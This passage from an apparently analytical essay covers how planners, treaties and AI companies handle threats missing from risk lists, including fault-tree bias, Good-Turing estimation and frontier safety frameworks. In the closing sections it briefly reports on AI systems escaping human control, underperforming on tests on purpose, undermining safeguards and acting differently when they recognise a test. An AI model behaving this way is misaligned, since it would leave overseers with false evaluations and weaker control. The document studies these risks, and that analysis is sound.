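| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition or mischief. When those branches were missing, the share given to "other" rose by only about 6 percentage points. Most of the missing share went to the branches that were still visible, with the battery's share rising from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely. This result is closer to what happens when a planner sets U to zero, which also lowers the total.

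Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that suggests, moving about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. But 29 mechanics are too few to determine how much expertise helps. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found the same pattern, by then known as "pruning bias". People who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

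In that paper, people who came up with more causes of failure gave "other" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. Thinking of many causes felt difficult, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many left. In further experiments, this feeling influenced people who knew little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on the causes they recalled. So asking newcomers to list as many unnamed threats as they can might leave them more confident in the existing list.

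*Fault Trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two. A threat register with separate entries for viruses, toxins and protein design, but only one for chemistry, could make biology look like a bigger share of the risk just because it has more entries.

Researchers disagree about why people neglect the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may not think of causes they can't see (availability), may be unsure which category a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes (credibility). To the extent that trust is the reason, the researchers partly caused the error by deliberately leaving out major causes. Specialists who write a threat list, however, try to include the major threats, so it is fairly sensible for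 readers to trust them.

The correct shares in the table are also other people's estimates, not real failure rates. Everybody in the study already knew that batteries go flat and needed only a reminder, but nobody can remind a planner of a capability that nobody has thought of. However, a planner has months to work and colleagues to consult, which the students didn't. The experiments are good evidence that people give too little weight to what a list omits, but they don't show how large a planner's error will be.

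### Counting what has been seen once

A planner who distrusts her judgement might prefer to calculate the chance of something new. Statisticians have a method for a similar problem. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Somebody draws some balls, notes their colours, and wants to know the chance that the next ball will be a colour that hasn't come up yet.

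The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

where N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of cases. If 6 kinds were seen once in 20 cases, the estimate is 6/20, or 0.3.

This works because each of the 20 cases can be treated as the next one after the other 19. It would have been new to someone who had seen only those 19 if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of 6 cases. In general, if kind j has probability pⱼ, the expected value of N₁/n is Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the chance that one particular draw is of kind j and the other n − 1 draws are not, so the sum is the average chance that a case is new after n − 1 others.

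*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) describes how biologists use the method to estimate how many genetic variants they have yet to find, and so how many more genomes they need to sequence. Even in ideal conditions, 20 cases give only a rough answer. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n, where n is the number of cases. For 20 cases, that means a typical error of about 0.17, so the true chance behind an estimate of 0.3 could easily be 0.13 or 0.47.

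The method assumes that the cases are independent draws from a single distribution, an assumption that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states explicitly. Conditions in AI are far from meeting it. A new model can make an attack possible that was impossible a month earlier, which changes the distribution. Attackers copy one another, so the cases aren't independent, and some look for whatever the defenders aren't watching. Planners also hear only about cases that companies detected and chose to publish.

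The estimated chance that the next case will be of a new kind also depends on how cases are sorted into kinds, and there is no way to tell from the data which sorting is right. Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse described six cases involving conventional weapons and five involving biology. If each field counts as one kind, the estimate is 0, because neither kind appeared only once, but it rises to 1 if all eleven cases are treated as separate kinds.

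Even a reliable estimate would give a planner only the chance that the next case is of a new kind, not what that kind would be or how much harm it would do, and U depends on both the chance and the harm. Forecasts of how many new kinds will appear also have a short range. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), they work well until the number of further cases equals the number already seen, and can become unstable after that. Twenty incidents would therefore support a forecast about roughly the next twenty, which might reach no further than the next generation of models.

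### Wonder weapons

Some analysts have identified part of the gap without quantifying it. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND testified to a US Senate subcommittee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of mental tasks. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. The first of the five problems is that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". He gives the example of a country so skilled at finding and exploiting flaws that a single first strike could wipe out an enemy's ability to retaliate in cyberspace.

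The idea defines a weapon by its effect, a decisive advantage for whoever gets it first, without specifying the capability behind it. This lets planners list a threat they can't describe. They can ask how their country would cope if a rival suddenly gained such an advantage, without first guessing where it would come from.

However, it doesn't give them a value for p or c, and it covers only the most extreme part of U. It leaves out, for example, an armed group that uses a chatbot to make its raids somewhat deadlier, because that group has no wonder weapon. The Washington Times (2025) reported the testimony as a warning about unforeseen weaponry. Such weaponry is hard to give examples of, and Mitre's only example was a kind of hacking, which planners were already watching more closely than almost anything else.

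Mitre's other four problems cover some of what the term leaves out: gradual shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who learn to make weapons, AI systems that act on their own, and instability caused by the race to build AGI. Mitre also says that in military history, adopting a new technology has mattered more than inventing it first. If that holds for AI, planners who wait for a sudden breakthrough could overlook an ordinary-looking capability that many armies adopt at once.

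### Objections to counting the remainder

Critics can fairly complain that nobody can test an estimate of U. In the worked example, the unlisted event had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, so ten years would pass without one about 95% of the time. A quiet decade would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether U was 50 or 1. This is a good reason not to publish a precise figure, but it doesn't justify using zero, which a quiet decade can't confirm either. Planners can test the part of U that consists of small, frequent incidents by counting how many of this year's incidents fit nothing on last year's list, but that won't reveal much about rare catastrophes.

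An agency that may choose its own value for U could also use the remainder to justify any budget. The harm can go beyond wasted money. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that an all-out race to AGI would put the United States at serious risk. The belief that the winner gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage would drive such a race, and talk of wonder weapons could encourage that belief.

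The best protection is to make anyone who appeals to U say how large it would have to be for their argument to hold. Suppose the planner with three scenarios can adopt only one of two measures. One would halve the risk from the worst scenario, saving 50 expected deaths a year. The other, more general measure would cut all harm by 20%, including harm from unlisted threats, saving 0.2 × (112 + U). The general measure is better only if U is above 138, which is more than the three listed scenarios combined. A planner who finds that implausible can reject the general measure without knowing what U is.

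The strongest practical objection is that detailed scenarios make people act. The 14 participants in the Munich exercise agreed that AI-related biological risks needed immediate action. The exercise had no comparison group, and many of those invited already worked on biosecurity or other security problems, so it is unclear how many people changed their minds because of the scenario. But other evidence also suggests that vividness prompts people to act. Slovic and colleagues note that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and fall as memories fade. A finance minister is unlikely to respond the same way to a warning about capabilities that nobody has identified. Rehearsals also need details, because a hospital can't practise treating patients unless the scenario specifies the injury and the treatment.

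Planners would therefore gain little by making their scenarios vaguer. They do risk treating a vivid scenario as likely, or as the worst that could happen. Every added detail, such as KILL-9's startup or its well-stocked rural compound, makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. Slovic and colleagues also quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. Officials who have rehearsed an engineered pandemic with 60 million deaths could easily come to treat that as an upper limit too.

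## Planning for threats nobody has named

Governments have often had to prepare for weapons, diseases and wars that they couldn't describe in advance. Treaty negotiators, health officials, defence planners and policy analysts do this in different ways, and anyone planning for AI threats can learn from their methods and from where each has failed.

### Catch-all rules

Lawmakers can cover an unknown threat by banning a purpose instead of a list of things. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule applies regardless of where the chemical came from or how it was made. If an AI model designs a new poison, producing it as a weapon will already be illegal.

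The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has the same kind of rule. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, member states may not develop or keep any biological agent or toxin in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification.

The chemical convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, but these only determine what inspectors monitor. The OPCW (2019) notes that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

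The Novichok nerve agents showed why that matters. In March 2018, somebody used one in Salisbury, England, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. A second exposure nearby that June killed Dawn Sturgess. The chemical was not on any of the schedules at the time (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019), but using it as a weapon already breached the convention.

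Member states added Novichok agents to the strictest schedule in November 2019, the first change to the lists since the convention took effect. Countries then had to declare these chemicals and submit to verification under particularly stringent rules, according to Costanzi Research. Inspectors visit declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate (UK government guidance, 2016). Without a list, they would have far less to check. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist quoted by The Wire, said the decision meant the OPCW could "keep tabs on these chemicals".

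The new list came into force in June 2020. That August, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent that the list didn't cover. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, concludes that no list will ever be complete. Some entries describe whole families of molecules, which makes the list broader but harder to use, because an official who isn't a chemist may be unable to tell whether a substance belongs to a family.

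A different weakness of the catch-all rule is that somebody has to prove the purpose and then act on it. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia to explain the Navalny poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, by Kelle's account, didn't address their questions. The convention also allows countries to demand a "challenge inspection", but none had done so over Navalny when Kelle wrote.

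Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024, and Russia said that he died of natural causes. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) announced that national laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The five governments accused Russia of breaching both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions. The law already covered even such an unusual poison, but that didn't protect Navalny.

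The same problem arises with tear gas, which police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. The European Union (2026) says Ukraine has documented more than 12,500 cases of Russian forces using riot control agents against its soldiers. That count comes from one side in the war, but OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed tear gas in samples from Ukraine. The convention defines riot control agents as chemicals that aren't on any schedule, so whether using them is legal depends entirely on the purpose.

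Enforcement is even weaker for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). A country that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the investigation. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), member states were still negotiating over compliance and verification in August 2026 and had five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a 2027 review conference.

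A catch-all rule therefore gives authorities the right to act against a new weapon as soon as it exists, but it doesn't help them find one. Each of these rules also covers only its own field, so neither convention would apply to an AI model that shut down a power grid.

### Placeholders

In February 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a list of diseases that most urgently needed research. The list included Ebola, Lassa fever and "Disease X", which stood for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people.

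A blank entry gives people a reason to fund tools that don't depend on knowing the threat. In 2018 and 2019 CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, supported three vaccine "platforms", methods that developers can quickly adapt to a new virus. The platforms came from Imperial College London, the University of Queensland and the German company CureVac.

When COVID-19 arrived, none of the three produced a vaccine that went into general use. Queensland stopped in December 2020 because its vaccine could cause false positives on HIV tests. CureVac's first vaccine was only about 48% effective, and Imperial gave up plans for a large trial as other vaccines became available.

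Some of the successful COVID-19 vaccines owed more to work on known diseases than to planning for unnamed ones. While studying MERS, which is caused by a related coronavirus, researchers had learned how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that works best in a vaccine. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health used this to choose a vaccine design within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and injected the first volunteer in March. The Oxford vaccine also built on earlier work on MERS.

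Disease X, WHO's placeholder for an unknown pathogen, may still have helped. In January 2020, before most governments had reacted to COVID-19, CEPI was ready to fund work on several vaccines. But CEPI was founded a year before WHO added Disease X to its list of research priorities, and it might have been ready anyway. Because the list covered only research, it didn't require anyone to stock masks or tests, and many countries ran short of both.

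WHO has since made its planning for unknown threats more specific. In 2022 it began a review that would cover more than 25 virus families and bacteria, as well as Disease X, according to The Indian Practitioner's *WHO to identify pathogens that could cause future outbreaks and pandemics*. WHO's meeting agenda *Pathogens Prioritization* (2024) says that a group of experts for each family judged whether any member could cause an international emergency, then proposed "prototype" pathogens to represent the family. Research on a prototype should give scientists a head start on its relatives, as research on MERS did for COVID-19.

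The results, published in July 2024, covered 1,652 pathogens, according to CIDRAP's *Global leaders stress importance of broad-based, cooperative research*. Richard Hatchett, the head of CEPI, said the approach would help the world respond to unforeseen variants and to unknown threats, now called "pathogen X".

Researchers can study a pathogen family, unlike a blank entry. But the next pathogen may come from a family that experts considered harmless, so it makes sense to keep the blank entry too. Planners concerned with AI could also combine the two. They could choose one representative task for each broad type of skill, such as finding software flaws or planning a chemical synthesis, and work out how to defend against it. They would also keep an entry for skills that fit none of the types, with a budget and a person responsible for it, because it would otherwise be easy to ignore.

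### Capability-based planning

For most of the 1990s, the US military planned to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, usually with Iraq and North Korea in mind. In its 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, the Defense Department focused less on who an enemy might be or where a war might happen, and more on how an enemy might fight, for example by using surprise or attacking information systems. The review set goals that would matter against many opponents, such as protecting bases and keeping networks running.

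Paul Davis of RAND worked out the method in more detail in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning* (2002). Planners start with a mission and vary the circumstances, including how much warning they get, what tactics the enemy uses and which allies help. They look for circumstances in which their forces would fail, then choose improvements within a fixed budget.

For example, a city could prepare its hospitals to treat 500 people with breathing difficulties in one day, instead of preparing specifically for a nerve agent. That ability would help after a nerve agent attack, during an outbreak of engineered pneumonia or after a fire at a chemical plant, so the city wouldn't need to predict which would happen.

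Critics say the method makes it harder to set priorities. The old standard was crude, but planners could test whether the military was able to win two wars. Without a named enemy, it is hard to say how much of any capability is enough, and every branch of the armed forces can describe its favourite programme as useful against some possible enemy. The city has the same problem, because the method gives it no reason to prepare for 500 patients rather than 5,000.

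Davis had tried to prevent this. His definition included choosing within a limited budget, and he kept named scenarios as test cases. The criticism applies better to planners who talk about capabilities but skip the difficult choices. Still, the 2018 US defence strategy again put named countries first, making competition with China and Russia its main priority. The change suggests that a large organisation finds it easier to set priorities with a particular opponent in mind. It doesn't prove that the method failed, because those countries had become more threatening by then.

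### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, set out another approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They argued that when experts can't agree on the probabilities, or even on how the system works, planners should look for a plan that does tolerably well in a wide range of futures rather than the best plan for the most likely future.

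Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They search the results for the conditions under which the plan does badly. Then they change the plan, or add a warning sign that would trigger a change later, and run the model again. They often score a plan by its *regret* in each future, meaning how much worse it does than the best available plan for that future.

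RAND researchers later used the method with a water agency in southern California. They found that the agency's long-term plan would do badly if, at the same time, the climate became drier, imported water became scarcer and less rain soaked into the ground. Even without knowing how likely that combination was, the agency could see that it should watch for those changes and prepare extra measures in case they came.

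Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, recommends a related approach, scenario planning, for AI policy, because neither AI experts nor professional forecasters have predicted AI well. But the possible futures multiply quickly. In a study by Kilian and colleagues, 14 variables describing the future of AI gave 15,116,544 possible combinations. The researchers asked experts to forecast each variable, then used a computational method to find four scenarios that captured clusters of those forecasts. This made the scenarios depend partly on forecasts, which scenario planning is meant to avoid.

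A computer can search many more futures than a person can, but it needs a model of how each plan would perform, and nobody has a well-tested model of AI-assisted attacks. The search also covers only the variables that someone thought to include, so a capability nobody listed could be missing from all 15 million futures.

Planners can partly get around this by varying the effects of an attack instead of its causes. An emergency service could test its plans against different numbers of injured people, different amounts of warning, and working or broken telephones. These tests would cover many attacks that nobody has imagined, because there are fewer ways for an attack to affect an emergency service than ways to carry one out.

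### One choice in numbers

Suppose a planner has the budget for only one of two measures, and that a serious AI-assisted attack would cause a loss of 100 if she did nothing. One measure reduces the loss to 10 if the attack is biological but does nothing otherwise. The other reduces the loss to 40 whether or not the attack is biological.

Let q be the chance that an attack, if one comes, is not biological. The expected loss with the specific measure is

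10 × (1 − q) + 100 × q = 10 + 90q

With the general measure it is always 40. The two are equal when q, the chance that an attack is non-biological, is one third, and the general measure is better when q is higher.

The planner could also compare regrets. She loses 30 more than she had to if she buys the general measure and the attack is biological, and 60 more if she buys the specific measure and the attack is something else. To minimize her largest possible regret, she would choose the general measure, whatever the value of q. But that choice can raise her expected loss. If q is only 5%, the expected loss is 14.5 with the specific measure and 25.5 higher with the general one. The threshold is usually more helpful, because people who disagree about q may still agree on whether it is above or below one third.

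The threshold also depends on how harmful the attacks are. If biological attacks were ten times as harmful, each one would cause a loss of 100 with the specific measure and 400 with the general one. The general measure would be better only if q exceeded five sixths. This is the best argument for spending mainly on biology, and it holds even if most attacks are not biological.

#### What evidence on transfer changes

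Suppose the planner expects four biological attacks and one other attack per century, so q is 20%. If a new AI model then comes out with much higher biology scores, her next step depends on what else has changed.

| What the planner learns | Biological attacks per century | Other attacks per century | q | Better measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 4 | 1 | 20% | Specific |
| Only biology skill has risen | 8 | 1 | 11% | Specific |
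| Skill has risen in every field, and all threats have doubled | 8 | 2 | 20% | Specific |
| Biology skill has risen a little and hacking skill a lot | 5 | 3 | 37.5% | General |

A specialised biological model would probably belong in the second row, since training on proteins or DNA doesn't teach a model to hack. A general-purpose model that improved through greater general capability might belong in the third. In that row, transfer doesn't change which measure is better, because all the threats grow by the same proportion. But the number of attacks doubles, so either measure is worth twice as much.

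The choice changes when AI skill grows faster in some fields than in others. In 2026 AI improved faster at hacking than at biology, which should raise q. But better skill doesn't always lead to more attacks. An attacker who can't get nuclear material can't build a nuclear weapon, however good the AI model is at physics, so nuclear threats would add little to the "other" column.

Chaining makes the columns harder to fill in. An attack that relies on stolen biological research is biological, but controls on protein-design tools may not stop it. The planner should count an attack as "biological" here only if the measure she is considering would work against it.

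She can also calculate how much more information would be worth. Suppose she thinks q is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The average is 30%, so she buys the specific measure and expects a loss of 37. If she could first learn the true value from a study, she would buy the specific measure at 10%, for a loss of 19, and the general one at 50%, for a loss of 40. Her expected loss would then be 29.5, so the study could save her up to 7.5. A study that could only move her estimate from 10% to 20% would be worth nothing for this decision, because she would buy the same measure either way.

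#### Buying some of each

Splitting the money helps only under certain conditions. The table compares two possibilities. In one, each measure gives half its protection for half the money. In the other, the first half of the money buys most of the protection. Spending it on the specific measure reduces the loss from a biological attack to 30, while spending it on the general measure reduces the loss from any attack to 50. In both cases, the general measure removes the same share of whatever loss the specific measure leaves.

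| Spending | Loss if biological | Loss if not | Expected loss, q = 20% | Expected loss, q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the specific measure | 10 | 100 | 28 | 55 |
| All on the general measure | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Half on each, half the protection | 38.5 | 70 | 44.8 | 54.3 |
| Half on each, most of the protection | 15 | 50 | 22 | 32.5 |

Splitting the money is never the best choice if half of it buys half the protection. But if the first half buys most of the protection, splitting is best whenever q is between about 9% and 71%. In that case the planner hardly needs to know q, and her largest regret falls to 10.

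Many safeguards seem to bring smaller gains with each addition. A city's first team trained to recognise unusual poisonings will probably achieve more than its fifth. Other safeguards, such as a vaccine factory, are worth little until they are complete, and half-funding two of them would be the worst choice. A planner should therefore ask what the first part of the money would buy before splitting it.

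### Safeguards that work across fields

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) starts from three scenarios: an AI system that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model, and the use of a model to develop biological weapons. Most of its ten recommendations to the US government would also help with other threats. These include emergency drills, a hotline staffed by people who know about AI and national security, and better protection for the weights of powerful models.

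| Safeguard | Useful in many fields | Useful mainly in one |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hotlines; monitoring how people use AI models | Testing sewage for viruses; chemical alarms; network monitoring |
| Response capacity | Hospital staff and beds; backup communications; drills | Vaccines; antidotes; software patches |
| Access control | Identity checks for powerful general-purpose models; protection of weights | Screening of DNA orders; export controls on chemicals |
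| Incident reporting | A shared system for reports from every field | Specialist investigation of each case |

Detection carries over least from one field to another. A laboratory that sequences everything in a sewage sample may find a virus nobody has seen before, but it won't detect a cyberattack on the water company. Monitoring how people use AI models covers more fields, but the person reading the alerts still has to recognise a dangerous request in a subject they may not know.

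Response capacity carries over best, because doctors can treat many injuries without knowing who caused them. But an attack on a hospital's computers could put its beds and backup plans out of use together, so hospitals should practise working without computers.

It also depends on cooperation that is hard to arrange during an emergency. Under the WHO Pandemic Agreement of 2025, countries are meant to share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens quickly. In July 2026 they still hadn't agreed on how to do this or how to share the resulting vaccines, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*.

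Controlling access to a general-purpose model can block misuse in several fields at once, including fields nobody has thought to test. This stops working once anyone can download the weights, and it does little against a group with a convincing cover story, like the one in the Munich exercise. Screening orders for DNA or chemicals is narrower, but it works even when the buyer has used a downloaded model, because the buyer still needs the materials. A planner who expects capable downloadable models should keep some of these narrow controls.

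Incident reporting is probably the cheapest of the four, and the only one that can add new entries to the list of threats. It can't help against the first attack of a new kind, and does little against a catastrophe that happens only once. Its value also depends on the reporting form. If the form offers only the categories on last year's threat list, people will file a new kind of incident under the closest existing category, much as the students in the car experiment blamed the battery for faults that belonged under the missing branches. A better form would ask people to describe what happened, which AI tools the attacker used and what the tools helped with. Someone who sees reports from every field would then choose the category.

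## How AI developers and regulators treat risks not on their lists

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It also had a placeholder for "unknown unknowns", much like WHO's Disease X. OpenAI (2025) still mentioned this entry in an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the version of the framework published two months later does not include it.

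### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI now divides the capabilities it watches into tracked categories, which have thresholds, and research categories, which don't. The tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before OpenAI tracks a capability, it has to find that the capability creates a risk meeting five criteria:

- *plausible*: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm
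- *measurable*: tests can closely track the potential for that harm
- *severe*: a plausible scenario reaches the company's bar for severe harm, such as thousands of deaths
- *net new*: nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021
- *instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it

An unlisted capability automatically fails the first two criteria, so OpenAI's testers don't spend time on vague fears. But it also means a capability gets its own threshold only after someone has worked out how it could cause a catastrophe.

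The other criteria can exclude threats that people already know about. For example, if chatbots make an armed group's frequent raids slightly deadlier, no single raid kills thousands, and the extra deaths add up too gradually to fit the criteria easily.

OpenAI's research categories are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capability. The company promises to develop threat models and better measurements for them, and to share summaries of its findings "where feasible". These commitments are much weaker than those for tracked categories. If a model reaches Critical in biology, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For nuclear and radiological capability, it lists only a "potential response" of heightening safeguards in consultation with the US government,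 and it doesn't define a level at which it must do so.

One tracked category, AI self-improvement, concerns unlisted risks at least indirectly. OpenAI worries that a model at the Critical level could speed up research so much that new risks would appear faster than the company could identify them. Thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at High, the level below Critical. OpenAI defines High as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. For a planner worried about unlisted capabilities, this rating may matter more than the one for biology, because a model's capacity to speed up AI research affects how quickly any list of threats goes out of date.

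### Different companies, different lists

OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, which removed the threshold for that risk. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

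thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's argument unconvincing. He pointed out that the old Critical threshold described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which is hard to dismiss as an ordinary content problem.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework already set "critical capability levels" for CBRN weapons, hacking and AI research, and in September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation. To choose these levels, it traces how a model could cause severe harm and asks how capable the model would have to be. OpenAI uses a similar approach, yet it had removed nearly the same field within the previous six months. A planner therefore can't assume a field is safe because a company's list omits it.

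Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic relies less on fixed thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, describes this change. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together. If a new model is "significantly more capable", the company has to discuss how it affects the previous report.

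An overall assessment can include a danger that fits no category. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview under this policy covered chemical and biological weapons and autonomy, but the company withheld an ordinary release because of the model's hacking ability. That was sensible, but planners can't count on such a decision in advance, because a duty to discuss how a model affects a report doesn't oblige the company to hold the model back.

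### The search that the EU Code requires

The European Union's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than these companies' own lists. Providers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", a risk of widespread harm across the EU.

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of human control over AI, hacking, and harmful manipulation. Each signatory must also look for others, in roughly these steps:

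1. List risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using evidence such as incidents with similar models.
2. Examine the nature of each risk, including how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
3. Examine its sources, such as the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the way people get access to it.
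4. Decide which risks are systemic, and write scenarios for them.

The provider then has to assess those risks and decide whether they are acceptable. Its testing must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

Anthropic has tested its own models' ability to work out where a stranger lives from social media posts. One stalker finding one home falls far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Under the Code, a provider that saw many such cases would have to consider the threat to public security and fundamental rights, though it might still decide that the risk wasn't systemic.

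However, the provider carries out this search itself, and every risk it finds means more work and possibly a delayed release. The EU's AI Office can question a list that looks incomplete, but its staff know less about the model than the provider does. The search can also miss a new kind of risk if the provider's incident reports record it under an existing category.

Outside rules can still change which risks a company tracks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show regulators how it complies with the EU Code and a California law. The document covers harmful manipulation, and one of its main risk categories includes all four kinds of CBRN threat. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework dropped manipulation and has no threshold for nuclear capability. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so it is unclear how much the broader list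 affects its release decisions.

### How reviewers grade the search for unknown risks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the written frameworks of twelve AI companies. Reviewers from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

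| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks. The reviewers looked for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers search for anything dangerous instead of working through a list. Most frameworks started from fixed categories, such as CBRN weapons and hacking, and had no process for noticing new ones.

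The reviewers may have been strict. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and one reviewer, Siméon Campos, had helped write the standard they applied. But strictness would lower all the scores, so it doesn't explain why the search for unknown risks scored even lower than the rest.

These grades are based on what companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practices may not match its documents, and that they checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. A company can look for unknown risks without promising to, and it may have a legal reason not to promise. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. Lawyers might well advise against promising to search for unknown risks, since it would be hard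 to prove that the company had searched enough.

The grades also predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but in November it still rated GPT-6.2 Astra in the same three tracked categories.

### Tests for things nobody has listed

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 includes two attempts to look beyond known threats in biology. One is EUREKA-Bench, the test in which a model invents new prediction methods. Turner quotes OpenAI's reasoning that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research "that are hard to anticipate". EUREKA-Bench therefore measures a model's ability to make discoveries, because OpenAI can't test for specific ones that nobody has made yet.

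The tasks include predicting what an enzyme does, how stable a protein is, and which bacteria a given virus can infect. OpenAI checks the predictions against results the model hasn't seen. Methods get separate scores for accuracy and novelty. The result to watch for is a high score on both, since a well-programmed textbook method scores high only on accuracy and an unusual method that doesn't work scores high only on novelty.

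This is one of the few tests aimed at a general source of surprises, but it covers only problems whose answers a computer can check, and a dangerous idea might show its value only in a laboratory. Planners also couldn't learn from a high score what to prepare for. Since OpenAI calls the test exploratory, a high score doesn't by itself require any new safeguard.

The other attempt was the exercise in which two pandemic experts found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at coming up with new threats. According to the passage Turner quotes, they kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate a non-specialist looking for an idea to pursue. They worked in a secure setting and shared no details outside the group.

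The expert testers' verdict is mildly reassuring about beginners, but less so about experts, who could supply half an idea and ask the model to develop it. OpenAI's Critical threshold is partly about what a model can do for an expert. The published verdict also doesn't compare the model's performance with anything, such as that of a graduate student or an older model. OpenAI had good reason to keep the details secret, but without them outsiders can't judge how hard the testers tried. If thezvi is right that the model does worse when it recognises a test, the verdict could also understate the model's ability.

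A short search can easily miss something rare. Suppose a model produces a dangerous new idea in 1% of attempts, and testers make 60 independent attempts. There is about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) that they see none. Someone who made 1,000 attempts would expect ten. A beginner might not recognise any of them among the other 990 answers, which is some protection, but an expert might.

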